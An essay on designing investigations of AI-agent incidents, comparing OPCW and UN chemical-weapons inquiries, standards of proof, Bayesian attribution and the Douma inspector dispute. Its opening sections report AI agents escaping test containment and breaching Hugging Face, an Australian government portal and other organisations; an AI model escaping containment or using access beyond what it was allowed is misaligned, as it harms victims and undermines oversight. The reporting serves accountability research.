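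The panel appears to have had no evidence of its own. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* repeats the brief's numbers of agents and messages, which are the same as METR's, and the press release mentions no interviews, site visits or records that the panel had obtained. A review of published evidence by experts from every region is useful, but the panel has probably repeated any mistakes METR made, so governments shouldn't count the brief as independent confirmation of METR's findings. They should give even less weight to OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in a monitoring database with an AI-generated summary and a notice that it does not represent the organisation's official views.

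Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, accuse the panel of treating a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery about models. They also object to the panel's opacity. OpenAI's chronology supports their first complaint, since people let the suspicious test continue in June and restarted the tests in July. But the panel did say that the immediate lesson was about neglect of basic cybersecurity, so the disagreement is largely about emphasis. OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

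The terms of METR's access may partly explain the panel's emphasis. The agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour but excluded the company's safeguards and response, so the best independent evidence was about the agents. A company that limits the first investigation can influence what later reports treat as the cause.

### Incidents that companies reported themselves

Outsiders know less about the other cases. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The company deserves credit for publishing this, but a developer that reviews its own tests decides how far back to look and what counts as a breach, and the public can't tell whether it found everything.

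In another case, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed a statistics portal used by Australia's social services agency, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. Because a foreign company's agents reached a government's system, this case is closer to the cross-border cases that an international body would handle. Australian officials could use the portal's logs to check what the agents requested and received. They would need records from OpenAI, which is outside their jurisdiction, to learn what instructions the agents had and whether the agents had visited other government sites.

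If a company delays telling a government about an intrusion, it can limit even the first kind of check, because an agency that doesn't know about the intrusion may delete its logs on the normal schedule. A reporting rule should therefore set a deadline that starts when the company discovers the incident, and require the company to state when that was.

### Investigating by consent

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI wrote in The Guardian in early September that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face incident had done so at OpenAI's discretion. A commenter on the LessWrong version of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, complained that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation.

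OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although METR and Redwood had secured the right to describe the scope and terms of their work in general terms. Their private report to OpenAI contained over 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version and withheld the rest, citing its intellectual property. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report.

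The best evidence for the critics comes from METR. Its investigators openly acknowledge that they worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator who hopes for another invitation has a reason to be lenient.

METR and Redwood worked quickly, however, publishing 28 days after agreeing the terms, while the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team (IIT) took ten months to produce its first report. METR accepts that a full investigation of causes could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower inquiry could establish the basic facts first. The work also required people who could use AI tools to analyse transcripts, often millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and recognise the tools' mistakes. A new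 government agency might struggle to hire people with these skills.

OpenAI also had legitimate secrets, because details of how it trains its models could help competitors. That justifies withholding some material from the public, but not from the investigators, who could read it under a duty of confidentiality. The need for speed and expertise is a reason to bring in METR, but not to let OpenAI choose the questions.

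The investigators relied on OpenAI's consent, but they got more access than it had first offered. The planned two days became six, and they obtained nearly all the relevant transcripts. OpenAI had already admitted responsibility, so cooperating could improve its reputation. A company that still denied involvement, or whose government had ordered it to keep quiet, would have much less reason to cooperate.

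### Comparison with the IIT

| | IIT in Syria | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Power to compel | None. Syria refused access, so the team worked from outside. | None. OpenAI agreed to give access, so the team worked inside. |
| Choice of investigators | The OPCW's Secretariat chose them, and none was Syrian. | OpenAI asked the two groups to do the work. |
| Choice of questions | Member states set the mandate, and the Secretariat chose the cases. | The parties agreed the questions, and OpenAI set the dates. |
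| Custody of evidence | The OPCW stored samples and sent them to approved laboratories. | OpenAI kept the transcripts and the model. |
| Publication | The OPCW published without Syria's approval. Member states can read a confidential annex under certain conditions. | OpenAI could redact the public report. A fuller version went only to OpenAI. |

An AI investigation would need both the IIT's independence from the suspect and METR's access to the evidence.

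The difference in custody affected the quality of the work. The METR team could not go back to the transcripts between visits. The published report mentions a detail that the team could not confirm for this reason, as well as early searches that they no longer remembered. Other researchers can't repeat the analysis without OpenAI's permission, whereas the OPCW could send its stored samples for new tests.

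The OPCW's rule on publication is also better, because it lets the states that have to judge the accusation read the confidential evidence. OpenAI could have let a regulator or Hugging Face read METR's fuller report in confidence.

### Proposals for an American investigation board

Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes and other transport accidents. It would have these features:

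- It could demand documents and testimony.
- It could examine the systems involved and work with outside experts such as METR.
- Clear criteria would determine when it could open an investigation, and it would have to keep to the incident in question.
- The law would protect some confidential information.
- One agency could take priority, so that companies did not face several investigations of the same facts.

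A board like this could keep METR's expertise without letting the company choose the questions. It also wouldn't depend on the company to invite it back.

Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, has gone further than Arnold and Llerena, whose plan is still only an outline, by introducing a bill. SC Media reports that it would create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations with five members, whom the president would appoint and the Senate confirm. The board could summon witnesses and would examine weaknesses in the AI supply chain and gaps in federal oversight. It will have no powers unless the bill becomes law.

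The bill's scope may be too narrow. According to SC Media's summary, the board would review attacks by AI agents on federal information systems or critical infrastructure. Hugging Face is a private company, so its breach would qualify only if the board counted the company as critical infrastructure. The Australian portal belongs to a foreign government and would probably not qualify. A board meant to investigate agents that escape from tests should be able to investigate any such escape, whoever the victim is.

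Either board could compel an American developer to hand over its logs but would have little power over a developer in China. It would also have trouble convincing a hostile government. If an American company's AI agents damaged a Chinese network and a board of presidential appointees found that nobody had ordered the attack, Beijing would object much as Ukraine did when Iran investigated its own missile crew. Aviation investigations give representatives of other states a role, but the published summaries of the two American proposals mention no similar role.

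## How certain a finding must be, and how to word it

An investigation board needs a standard of proof, which is a rule about how much evidence it must have before it names anyone. A board with full access to a developer's logs might be almost certain whose agent caused the damage but much less sure who gave the orders. Its report has to make that difference clear to governments that may act on the findings.

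### Five standards

| Standard | What it requires | Who uses it | Rough probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Facts suggesting that someone may have done it | Police making arrests under the European Convention on Human Rights; some UN inquiries | No agreed figure |
| Reasonable grounds to believe | Enough reliable information for a prudent person to believe it | The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team (IIT); many UN inquiries; the International Criminal Court (ICC) for arrest warrants | No agreed figure |
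| Balance of probabilities | It is more likely true than not | Civil courts in many countries; some international tribunals | Over 50% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | It is much more likely true than not | American civil courts in fraud cases; some international tribunals | Often put at about 75% |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable doubt remains | Criminal courts, including the ICC for convictions | Often put at 90% or more, though courts avoid giving a figure |

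Only the balance of probabilities is defined by a number. In a survey published in 1982, American federal judges on average put reasonable suspicion at about 30%, clear and convincing evidence at 75% and beyond reasonable doubt at 90%, but individual judges disagreed widely. If investigators name a state on "reasonable grounds", that state can't tell whether they thought the accusation 45% or 95% likely.

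Tribunals also choose different standards for similar accusations. *Annexe 4* (2015), a legal argument on the website of the Russian businessman Mikhail Khodorkovsky, concerns claims that a state acted in bad faith. In the rulings it cites, the standards range from prima facie evidence (just enough to call for an answer) to clear and convincing evidence. The annex argues one side's case for a low standard, so its selection of rulings may be one-sided.

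The same word can also mean different things. The UN–OPCW Joint Investigative Mechanism (JIM) needed at least "sufficient" evidence to name a perpetrator. According to the OPCW, prosecutors need "sufficient" evidence to arrest and indict a suspect under Syria's criminal code. In a Lund University thesis, Amanda Bills finds that the International Court of Justice (ICJ) asks for "sufficient" evidence in its less grave cases and decides case by case what that means.

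### How the IIT and the JIM described their evidence

The IIT names a perpetrator when it has enough reliable information for "an ordinarily prudent person to reasonably believe" that the party was involved. In a footnote to its first report, the team calls this standard akin to reasonable suspicion and cites the same page of a UN inquiry on Darfur as an example of both. But it also says that an objective observer would conclude that a violation "was committed", whereas the European test for an arrest is only whether someone may have committed an offence.

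The summary of that report adds a stricter claim, that the team's conclusions were the only ones it could reasonably have reached. ICC judges have ruled that this is a higher standard than "reasonable grounds to believe". In 2009 a panel left genocide out of the arrest warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, because genocidal intent was not the only reasonable conclusion from the evidence. The appeals judges reversed that decision in 2010, holding that the panel had demanded more than the standard required. The IIT was probably describing the strength of its evidence on Ltamenah, but a reader could easily mistake the summary's wording for the threshold.

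The OPCW says in its fifth report that international fact-finding bodies have "consistently adopted" reasonable grounds as their standard. That is too strong, because the JIM used its own scale.

The JIM's leadership panel drew up that scale itself, as its fourth report, United Nations (2016), confirms. The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *First report* (2016) sets out three grades:

- Overwhelming evidence is "highly convincing".
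- Substantial evidence is "very solid".
- Sufficient evidence is credible and reliable enough for a finding that a party was involved.

The panel also promised to tell the Security Council when its evidence was insufficient. Grading the evidence was a good idea, but these definitions don't distinguish "highly convincing" evidence from "very solid" evidence.

The panel investigated nine cases for its third report and had enough information to reach a conclusion in three, its head said in a statement published by the United Nations. According to the United Nations' *Joint Investigative Mechanism Presents Its Third Report to Security Council* (2016), the panel held Syrian forces responsible for the attacks at Talmenes and Sarmin, and ISIL responsible for the one at Marea. The count doesn't show how close the panel came to a conclusion in the other six cases.

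The grades had almost stopped being useful by the time of the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Seventh report* (2017). The panel had "sufficient" evidence that Syria had released sarin at Khan Sheikhoun and was "confident" of Syria's responsibility, without defining "confident". It used the same two words for its finding that ISIL had fired mustard shells at Umm Hawsh, although the evidence there was quite different. The shells had a range of one to two kilometres, which left only ISIL and the Syrian Democratic Forces as possible attackers, and the panel thought it very unlikely that the Syrian Democratic Forces had fired them.

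The panel worded its individual points much better, so a reader who disagrees can see exactly which step to dispute. It said that an ingredient of the Khan Sheikhoun sarin had "most likely" come from Syria's original stockpile, but that this did not show who had released the sarin. It also reported that its experts considered a bomb on the ground less likely than one from the air, because they had expected a ground explosion to do more damage to the surroundings and no witness had described one, but that they could not completely rule it out.

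### What the International Court of Justice demands

The ICJ requires more certainty for graver charges. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, it rejected a claim that Yugoslavia had laid mines in the channel with Albania's connivance, because the evidence was not certain enough for so grave a charge. The judges did find against Albania, on indirect evidence that in their view left no room for reasonable doubt.

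When Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide, the court required "fully conclusive" evidence both that genocide had happened and that it was attributable to Serbia. If the evidence of intent was circumstantial, genocidal intent had to be the only reasonable inference. To find that Serbia had failed to prevent the killing, the court required a high level of certainty, in proportion to the seriousness of the allegation.

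The accuser has to meet the standard. According to the legal website Just Security, the court need not accept an accusation merely because the accused state offers no evidence. The judges examine the accuser's evidence and reject the claim unless that evidence fully convinces them. The IIT similarly refused to treat Syria's silence as a sign of guilt.

Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (May 2026) described the International Court of Justice's approach to evidence as designed to make genocide findings rare. Six months later, the court found for the first time that a state had committed genocide. Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026) reports that the judges ruled against Myanmar nine to six and called genocidal intent "the only reasonable inference". The judges considered two other possible aims, fighting insurgents and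 driving the Rohingya out, and rejected both.

According to Outlook India's *Rohingya Genocide Verdict*, the six dissenters questioned whether the evidence of intent met the required standard. If six of the fifteen judges were not convinced, "the only reasonable inference" can't mean an inference that every reasonable person would draw. Strict wording does not produce agreement, and an AI body with members from rival states should expect even less agreement.

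Myanmar's lawyers said that a UN fact-finding mission that reported genocidal acts was biased and that its conclusions fell short of the standard of proof for genocide, according to The Financial Express' *Rohingya survivors expect UN's highest court to find Myanmar committed genocide*. Their objection about the standard had some merit, because the mission, like the IIT, had used reasonable grounds. But a finding on reasonable grounds can still lead to a case in which judges examine the evidence more strictly. In Gambia's case against Myanmar, the International Court of Justice heard three witnesses and an expert for Gambia and one witness for Myanmar, according to *ICJ*, a timeline by IIMM, the UN body that collects evidence on Myanmar.

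### Likelihood and confidence

American intelligence agencies distinguish likelihood from confidence, while the JIM's word "confident" covers both. Likelihood is the probability that a statement is true, and confidence is the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind that estimate. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. If an untested informer's report makes an attack by a certain group look 90% likely, the analyst should have little confidence in that figure.

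Intelligence Community Directive 203, in its 2015 version, gives analysts a fixed vocabulary for likelihood:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The directive forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. Stating confidence separately also lets agencies disagree openly. In January 2017 the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency all judged that Russia had tried to help Donald Trump win the presidency, the CIA and the FBI with high confidence and the National Security Agency with moderate confidence.

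Anthropic said "with high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group had misused Claude, but it did not say how likely this was. The phrase does not necessarily mean that the company was almost certain, though a reader might assume so.

### Three suspects and two clues

Suppose an AI agent has disrupted hospitals in several countries. Based on earlier attacks of this kind, investigators start with a 20% probability that state X was responsible, 50% that a criminal group was, and 30% that an imitator was trying to frame X.

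The investigators then find that the agent worked from servers X had used before, and that the operator's instructions contain phrases typical of X's language. For each suspect, they estimate how likely each of these clues would be if that suspect were responsible. They multiply these figures by the suspect's starting probability, then divide each product by the sum of all three products (0.174) so that the results add up to 100%. All the numbers here are invented.

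| | State X | Criminal group | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Likelihood of the shared servers | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Likelihood of the language traces | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Product | 0.096 | 0.015 | 0.063 |
| Result | 55% | 9% | 36% |

The case against X easily meets the standard of reasonable suspicion. It only just meets the balance of probabilities, and it falls well short of clear and convincing evidence or proof beyond reasonable doubt. Whether it meets "reasonable grounds" depends on which of the IIT's phrases a body adopts. A prudent person might believe that X did it, but this is not the only reasonable conclusion, because there is a 36% chance that an imitator did. In the American vocabulary, X is barely "likely", which also covers a probability of 79%.

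The language traces look like strong evidence, since they are 80% likely if X is responsible. But they are 70% likely if an imitator is. What matters is the ratio between the two:

0.8 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.14

The traces therefore raise the odds of X against the imitator by only 14%, while the shared servers double them (0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2). Someone framing X would write in X's language, and a language model makes that easy. The traces are stronger evidence against the criminal group, whose probability would be 19% without them.

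Multiplying the likelihoods is correct only if the clues are independent for each suspect. An imitator who has taken over X's old servers will almost certainly add the right language too. If the likelihood of the traces for such an imitator is 0.95 instead of 0.7, the probability is about 49% for X and 44% for the imitator. If the phrases were in old files already on the servers, they add no evidence, and the probability for X falls to 46%. In both cases the finding no longer meets even the balance of probabilities. The JIM guarded against a similar mistake by looking for circular reporting, in which several sources repeat one original claim.

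The starting probabilities matter just as much. X's government might say investigators should have begun at 10%, with the other two suspects sharing the rest in the same proportion as before. X would then end at about 35%. Investigators can't prove their starting point is right, but they can publish it with the weight they gave each clue, so that others can substitute their own figures.

The investigators would do better to gather more evidence than to argue over the starting point. To be 95% confident that X was responsible, they would need a third independent clue about 15 times as likely if X was responsible as if either of the others was. Two more clues like the language traces would fall far short, but a payment record linking the agent's account to one of X's ministries might be enough.

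### Evidence that the accused state cannot see

Suppose next that an intelligence service supplied the language traces and won't let X examine them. If the investigators leave the traces out, the probability that X was responsible falls to 46%, so a finding that X was more likely than not responsible would depend on evidence that X can't answer.

Investigators accept such evidence because governments often have the only intercepts, radar tracks or satellite images of an event. Twelve states gave information to the JIM for its last two cases. An intelligence service may have good reason to hide how it got the material, since a state that learns that a channel is insecure will stop using it. For an AI attack, the most revealing evidence might come from a spy inside a ministry or from secret access to a foreign network.

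The accused state can't check whether an intercept is genuine, whether the translation is right or whether the supplier left something out. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. He cited four human sources, but the main one was a defector who had made the story up, and American military intelligence had already marked another as a fabricator. The Council could not have discovered either fact from the presentation. A month later the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries, which it could establish because it had obtained copies.

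The JIM reviewed states' information in the same way as other material and always looked for further information from at least one other independent source. That helps if investigators can tell that the second source is independent. The IIT's confidential annexes help only partly, because a government can read a paragraph about an intercept but still can't examine the intercept itself.

Nayak and colleagues say that any workable system for attributing cyberattacks would need a rule excluding claims that rest on classified evidence the accused state cannot test, but they don't draft one. They also suggest that states could protect their sources by submitting evidence under seal, as at the ICC. The two ideas conflict unless the accused state is allowed to see the sealed evidence, which intelligence services most want to prevent.

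The ICC faced this difficulty in June 2008, when its judges halted the trial of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, before it began. Prosecutors had collected more than 200 documents, mostly from the UN, under promises of confidentiality, so they could not show the defence the ones that might help Lubanga. The trial opened in January 2009, after the suppliers agreed to disclosure. Suppliers may therefore agree to disclosure when the case would otherwise be lost, although the UN was probably easier to persuade than an intelligence service would be.

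A complete ban would be too strict, because a secret tip can lead investigators to evidence that they can show. They might learn from an intercept which cloud company to ask and then get the rental records openly. A practical rule for an AI body would have four parts:

- Secret evidence may guide the search, but the finding must meet the standard without it.
- If secret evidence points away from the accused state, the investigators must take it into account.
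- The report must say whether the investigators received secret evidence and whether the conclusion would change without it.
- A state that refuses an offer to examine evidence cannot later object that it had no chance to test it.

Under this rule, some guilty states would escape a finding because the only proof was secret. Their accusers could still publish the accusation under their own names, as they do now. An international body would add little by endorsing evidence it could not publish either.

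### Choosing between a low standard and a high one

A low standard lets a body publish sooner, which helps when companies may delete logs within months and the attacker may strike again. But a false accusation could lead to sanctions or retaliation against the wrong country while the real attacker goes free. A high standard makes such mistakes rarer but leaves more attackers unnamed. This would be a serious problem for AI attacks if imitating another attacker is easy, because a careful state could always keep the evidence against it short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

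A simple calculation shows how the costs determine the threshold. If wrongly naming a state is four times as harmful as failing to name a guilty one, investigators should name it only when the probability is above:

4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 80%

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but the calculation shows why one standard should not govern every decision. An unnecessary request to preserve logs does a company little harm, so reasonable suspicion should be enough to make one. The ICC similarly raises its standard at each stage, requiring reasonable grounds for an arrest warrant, substantial grounds to send a case to trial, and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict.

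The IIT defends "reasonable grounds" as a suitable standard for serious allegations that courts should then investigate further. That is a good argument for individual suspects, since a trial comes before any punishment. But the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 although no court had tested the IIT's findings. An AI body should assume that governments will treat its finding as settling the facts, so it should name a state only on clear and convincing evidence, defined as a likelihood of at least 80% with at least moderate confidence.

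Investigators can keep a high standard and still report some of what they found. In February 2023 the international team investigating the downing of Flight MH17 reported "strong indications" that President Putin had decided to supply the missile system, but said the evidence was not conclusive enough for a prosecution. Such a statement publicly accuses someone without meeting the standard. When a case reaches only 55%, a safer course is to publish what happened, say that the evidence against every suspect did not meet the standard, and give the probabilities in confidence to the states involved, including X. Someone may leak them, but that would do less harm than an official accusation that is almost as likely to be wrong as right.

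### Writing the finding

Suppose that the investigators do find a payment record, 15 times as likely if X was responsible as otherwise. X's probability rises to about 95%, the imitator's falls to 4% and the criminal group's to 1%. They might then write:

> It is very likely (80–95%) that state X carried out the attack. The panel has moderate confidence in this estimate because it obtained the payment record directly from the bank but could not interview the account holder. The panel cannot completely exclude the possibility that an imitator framed X. An imitator could have copied the language and taken over the servers, but would also have needed to use a ministry's bank account, and the bank found no sign of unauthorised access. The finding does not depend on secret evidence.

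The range reflects the uncertainty better than a bare "95%" would, because the figures behind it are judgments. The panel also explains its confidence specifically enough that X's government could respond by producing the account holder.

An alternative explanation deserves the same care as the main finding. Yuji Iwasawa, the ICJ's president, explained why the court rejected Myanmar's account by pointing out that soldiers had singled out young children, burned village after village and attacked people who were running away. He called this "not consistent with an intent to conduct counterinsurgency operations", according to The Rio Times' *World Court Rules Myanmar Committed Genocide* (2026). Naming the facts that the alternative could not explain is more persuasive than saying that the court had found it implausible.

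Each link in the case also needs its own likelihood, which the IIT's single label at Kafr Zeita did not provide. An AI report should give separate estimates for which model the agent used, which account ran it, who controlled the account and whether that person was working for a state. If the links are 99%, 95%, 90% and 70% likely, each assuming that the earlier ones are right, the chance that the whole chain holds is:

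0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70 ≈ 59%

A summary that mentioned only the 99% would badly mislead the governments reading it. The panel should instead name the account and the person, if allowed, and say that it has not established whether a state was behind them.

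## Answering leaks, internal dissent and rival accounts

A carefully worded finding can still lose support if someone who worked on the investigation says it left out evidence. Two OPCW inspectors said this about the organisation's report on Douma, a town near Damascus where dozens of people died on 7 April 2018. Their dissent became the main argument of those who believe Syrian rebels staged a chemical attack there. The OPCW's conclusion has withstood scrutiny much better than its treatment of the two inspectors.

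### What the Fact-Finding Mission concluded

On 14 April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites in response to the attack, before OPCW inspectors had reached the scene. A report that found no chemical attack would have embarrassed three powerful members of the organisation. This gave critics a motive to point to, though it doesn't show that anyone influenced the report.

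According to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Says Chlorine Used in Syria Attack*, the Fact-Finding Mission (FFM) could not visit until about two weeks after the attack. It took samples from two buildings. At one, a yellow gas cylinder lay over a hole in the roof, and people had died on the floors below. At the other, which had been empty, a similar cylinder lay on a bed beneath a hole in the ceiling.

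In its final report of 1 March 2019, the FFM stated its conclusions with different degrees of confidence. It found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon. The chemical contained reactive chlorine, a category that includes bleach, and was "likely" chlorine gas. Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019) notes that the FFM called it only "possible" that the gas came from the two cylinders. The FFM found no evidence of nerve agents.

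### What the two inspectors claimed

Ian Henderson, one of the inspectors, wrote a 15-page engineering assessment dated two days before the final report. He argued that the cylinders had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. In May 2019 the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, a quasi-academic group sympathetic to Syria's government, published the leaked document. The group declared staging proven "beyond reasonable doubt", although Henderson had written only about probabilities, according to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them right* (2026). Al-Bab is a blog that has long argued against claims of staging.

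The OPCW replied that Henderson's assessment touched on who was responsible, which lay outside the FFM's mandate. It told him to pass the assessment to the new Investigation and Identification Team (IIT). This answer was weak because the FFM had itself consulted experts in engineering, ballistics and metallurgy about the same cylinders.

The other inspector, Brendan Whelan, was a chemist and the main author of a draft interim report of more than 100 pages. In July 2018 the OPCW published a 34-page version and kept back the rest for further analysis. In October 2019 Whelan, using the name "Alex", presented his complaints in Brussels to a panel convened by the Courage Foundation, which has close links to WikiLeaks. The panel sided with him. WikiLeaks then released one email in November, five documents in December and more later. Al-Bab points out that four of the first six concerned the interim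 report, so they contained little about the evidence that the FFM analysed later.

Whelan (2026) makes two scientific complaints about the final report. He says it omitted the opinion of German toxicologists, who had ruled out chlorine as the cause of more than 40 deaths, and the finding that levels of trichlorophenol, a chlorinated chemical, were no higher than in the ordinary environment. He says he was objecting to bias in the investigation, not necessarily denying that an attack had happened.

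Russia and Syria used the dispute, but José Bustani, a former OPCW Director-General, also supports the inspectors and, according to Whelan, so do four former OPCW team leaders. Their experience is a reason to examine the complaints, though it is not evidence about what killed the people in Douma.

### How the IIT tested the staging theory

Nearly four years after Henderson wrote his assessment, the IIT's third report, OPCW (2023), concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders and that the chlorine had killed 43 people whom it could name. The team brought in a chemist, a toxicologist and two trajectory and impact experts who had not worked on the case before. It examined these rival explanations, several of which came from Syria and Russia:

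| Rival explanation | What the IIT examined | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Someone spread bleach | Concrete, wood, fabric and paint | A chemical that forms only in concentrated chlorine gas |
| The chemicals came from old pesticide | The same samples | No trace of the pesticide's main ingredient |
| Someone moved bodies from elsewhere | Videos, photographs and medical accounts | No wounds from blasts or blows, and deaths at most 9 to 16 hours old |
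| Someone placed the cylinders by hand | Damage to the cylinders, drop trials and almost 80,000 simulated trajectories | Marks on one cylinder that matched metal mesh on the roof, as a fast impact would leave |
| An explosion made the hole in the roof | Walls and debris | No fragments or damage pattern from an explosion at the crater |

The chemistry is the best evidence against bleach. Concrete and wood contain phenols, to which bleach or chlorine gas can add chlorine atoms one at a time. Either can add three, which produces trichlorophenol. Adding a fourth is much harder, and the IIT's chemist knew of no study in which bleach had done it. The laboratories found tetrachlorophenol, which has four chlorine atoms, in samples from both buildings. Tetrachlorophenol also occurs as a contaminant in a wood pesticide, but that pesticide consists mainly of a compound with five chlorine atoms, which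 none of the samples contained.

Conifer wood from both buildings held another pair of chemicals that only chlorine gas can produce together. Scientists had not documented this pair before the attack. A forger would have had to treat the wood with acid and bleach in turn, rinse it in between, and guess which pieces the inspectors would take.

The evidence of tetrachlorophenol at the building where people died came from a single piece of concrete, which a third party had collected on 8 April. The IIT reconstructed the sample's chain of custody, but one taken by inspectors would have been better. At the other building, the FFM's inspectors collected the pillow cover and paint that contained the compound.

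These results also weaken Whelan's complaint about trichlorophenol. A control sample taken 20 metres from the entrance to the first building contained no reportable chlorinated phenols, so general contamination does not explain the levels inside. This was only one control, but the tetrachlorophenol and the wood evidence support the same conclusion without it.

The German opinion is harder to answer. The IIT's toxicologist read anonymised accounts from 55 people and concluded that the symptoms fitted a sudden, heavy dose of chlorine. Two computer models showed lethal concentrations on every floor within three minutes and a blocked stairwell, which would explain why people collapsed on the stairs. But the public report's section on symptoms does not mention the Germans. TRANSCEND Media Service's *‘Highly Protected’*, a repost of an article that sides with Whelan, reports that the OPCW has since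 admitted concealing their advice. Whelan met the Germans in June 2018, before the FFM had done most of its analysis, so they might have changed their minds. The OPCW could ask them to review the later evidence, then publish their answer.

The evidence about the bodies has a smaller gap. Their stiffness rules out that the people died days earlier, but not that they died elsewhere that afternoon. The absence of wounds and the pattern of gas in the building are stronger evidence.

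A video from shortly after the attack shows the end of the rooftop cylinder as white, while photographs from the next day show it as yellow. The IIT attributed the white to frost, which forms when liquefied gas escapes quickly and would not form on an empty cylinder that someone had carried upstairs. Before the FFM arrived, people moved objects on the roof and turned the cylinder around. The IIT called these changes immaterial without explaining why in much detail, although it had photographs taken before them.

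Nobody can now repeat the measurements on the cylinders. In 2018 Syria told the OPCW that it was storing them securely for its own investigation. In July 2021 it reported that they had been lost in an airstrike the month before. Russia had a chance to support its account, but when the OPCW asked it for information in January 2022, it replied that the IIT's mandate was unlawful and supplied no evidence.

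Overall, the evidence strongly favours an air attack. The critics' *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission* objected that the FFM had considered no competing explanation, and the IIT's work largely answers that objection. *How the OPCW's investigation of the Douma incident was nobbled* goes further, demanding an independent re-examination of every earlier OPCW investigation of alleged chemical attacks in Syria. The omission of an expert opinion in the Douma investigation is a reason to check whether other reports left out similar advice, but not to presume that all of them are wrong.

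### How the OPCW treated the inspectors

In July 2019 the Director-General, Fernando Arias, opened an inquiry into the leaks. His deputy, Odette Melono, told member states in *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General* (2020) that she had led it with help from two outside investigators. The team interviewed 29 people. Henderson declined to take part, and Whelan set conditions that the OPCW would not accept.

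The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) found that Henderson, whom it calls Inspector A, engaged university professors even though his team leader had told him not to contact outsiders. He misled them into thinking that the OPCW had officially hired them and gave them a USB drive containing highly protected material. The report also found that Whelan, called Inspector B, kept discussing confidential information with staff after he left in August 2018. The inquiry could not establish that either man had sent the assessment to the website.

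The OPCW had good reason to enforce secrecy, since people who knew about the attack faced threats. But the inquiry also dismissed the inspectors' views because the inspectors had incomplete information. Henderson had not seen the witness interviews, the laboratory results or the outside experts' work, and Whelan left before most of the analysis. Those gaps are a reason to doubt that either inspector could judge the whole case, but they do not refute a calculation about whether a falling cylinder would make a particular hole. Someone with the missing data could have shown Henderson where he went wrong.

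Arias told member states that the inspectors' conclusions were "erroneous, uninformed, and wrong". The inquiry proposed more confidentiality training and a review of the secrecy rules and the code of conduct, but nothing to help staff raise a scientific objection.

Whelan had written to Arias about the toxicology in March 2019, two months before the leak. He says he received no reply until June, when Arias reminded him of his secrecy agreement. He later learned of an email in which Arias's chief of cabinet told two staff members that the Director-General's instructions were "to not engage with this person". By then Whelan was a suspect in the leak inquiry, so the instruction is understandable. The earlier silence is harder to defend, especially since Whelan had also agreed to the interim report in writing and was probably still open to persuasion.

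The OPCW answered hostile governments more fully than it answered him. In May 2019, it published written replies to technical objections from Syria and Russia (OPCW, 2019). It later published replies to Syria's questions about the leak inquiry.

The administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes at many international bodies, eventually reversed the sanction against Whelan and awarded him €20,000 of the €350,000 he had sought. Al-Bab explains that the judges ruled on whether the OPCW had followed due process, although Whelan's supporters called the judgment a vindication of his claims about Douma. The judgment is good evidence that the OPCW treated Whelan unfairly, but it doesn't help establish whether chlorine was used.

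### Spies and stolen documents

An attribution body also has to protect its files from the governments it investigates. Dutch military intelligence stopped a Russian operation against the OPCW's networks on 13 April 2018, six days after the attack on Douma, and found equipment for intercepting wifi traffic. Reuters' *Dutch Authorities Say They Disrupted Russian Attempt to Hack Chemical Weapons Watchdog* (2018) reports that four Russians had arrived three days earlier, while the OPCW was verifying the substance used in an attack that March.

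The equipment had also been in Brazil, Switzerland and Malaysia, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Disruption of a GRU cyber operation in The Hague* (2018). One officer had taken part in an operation against Malaysia's investigation of Flight MH17. DutchNews.nl (2018) adds that data on a laptop pointed to an earlier hack of the World Anti-Doping Agency. The Dutch account does not connect the Hague operation with the Douma leaks, which began a year later.

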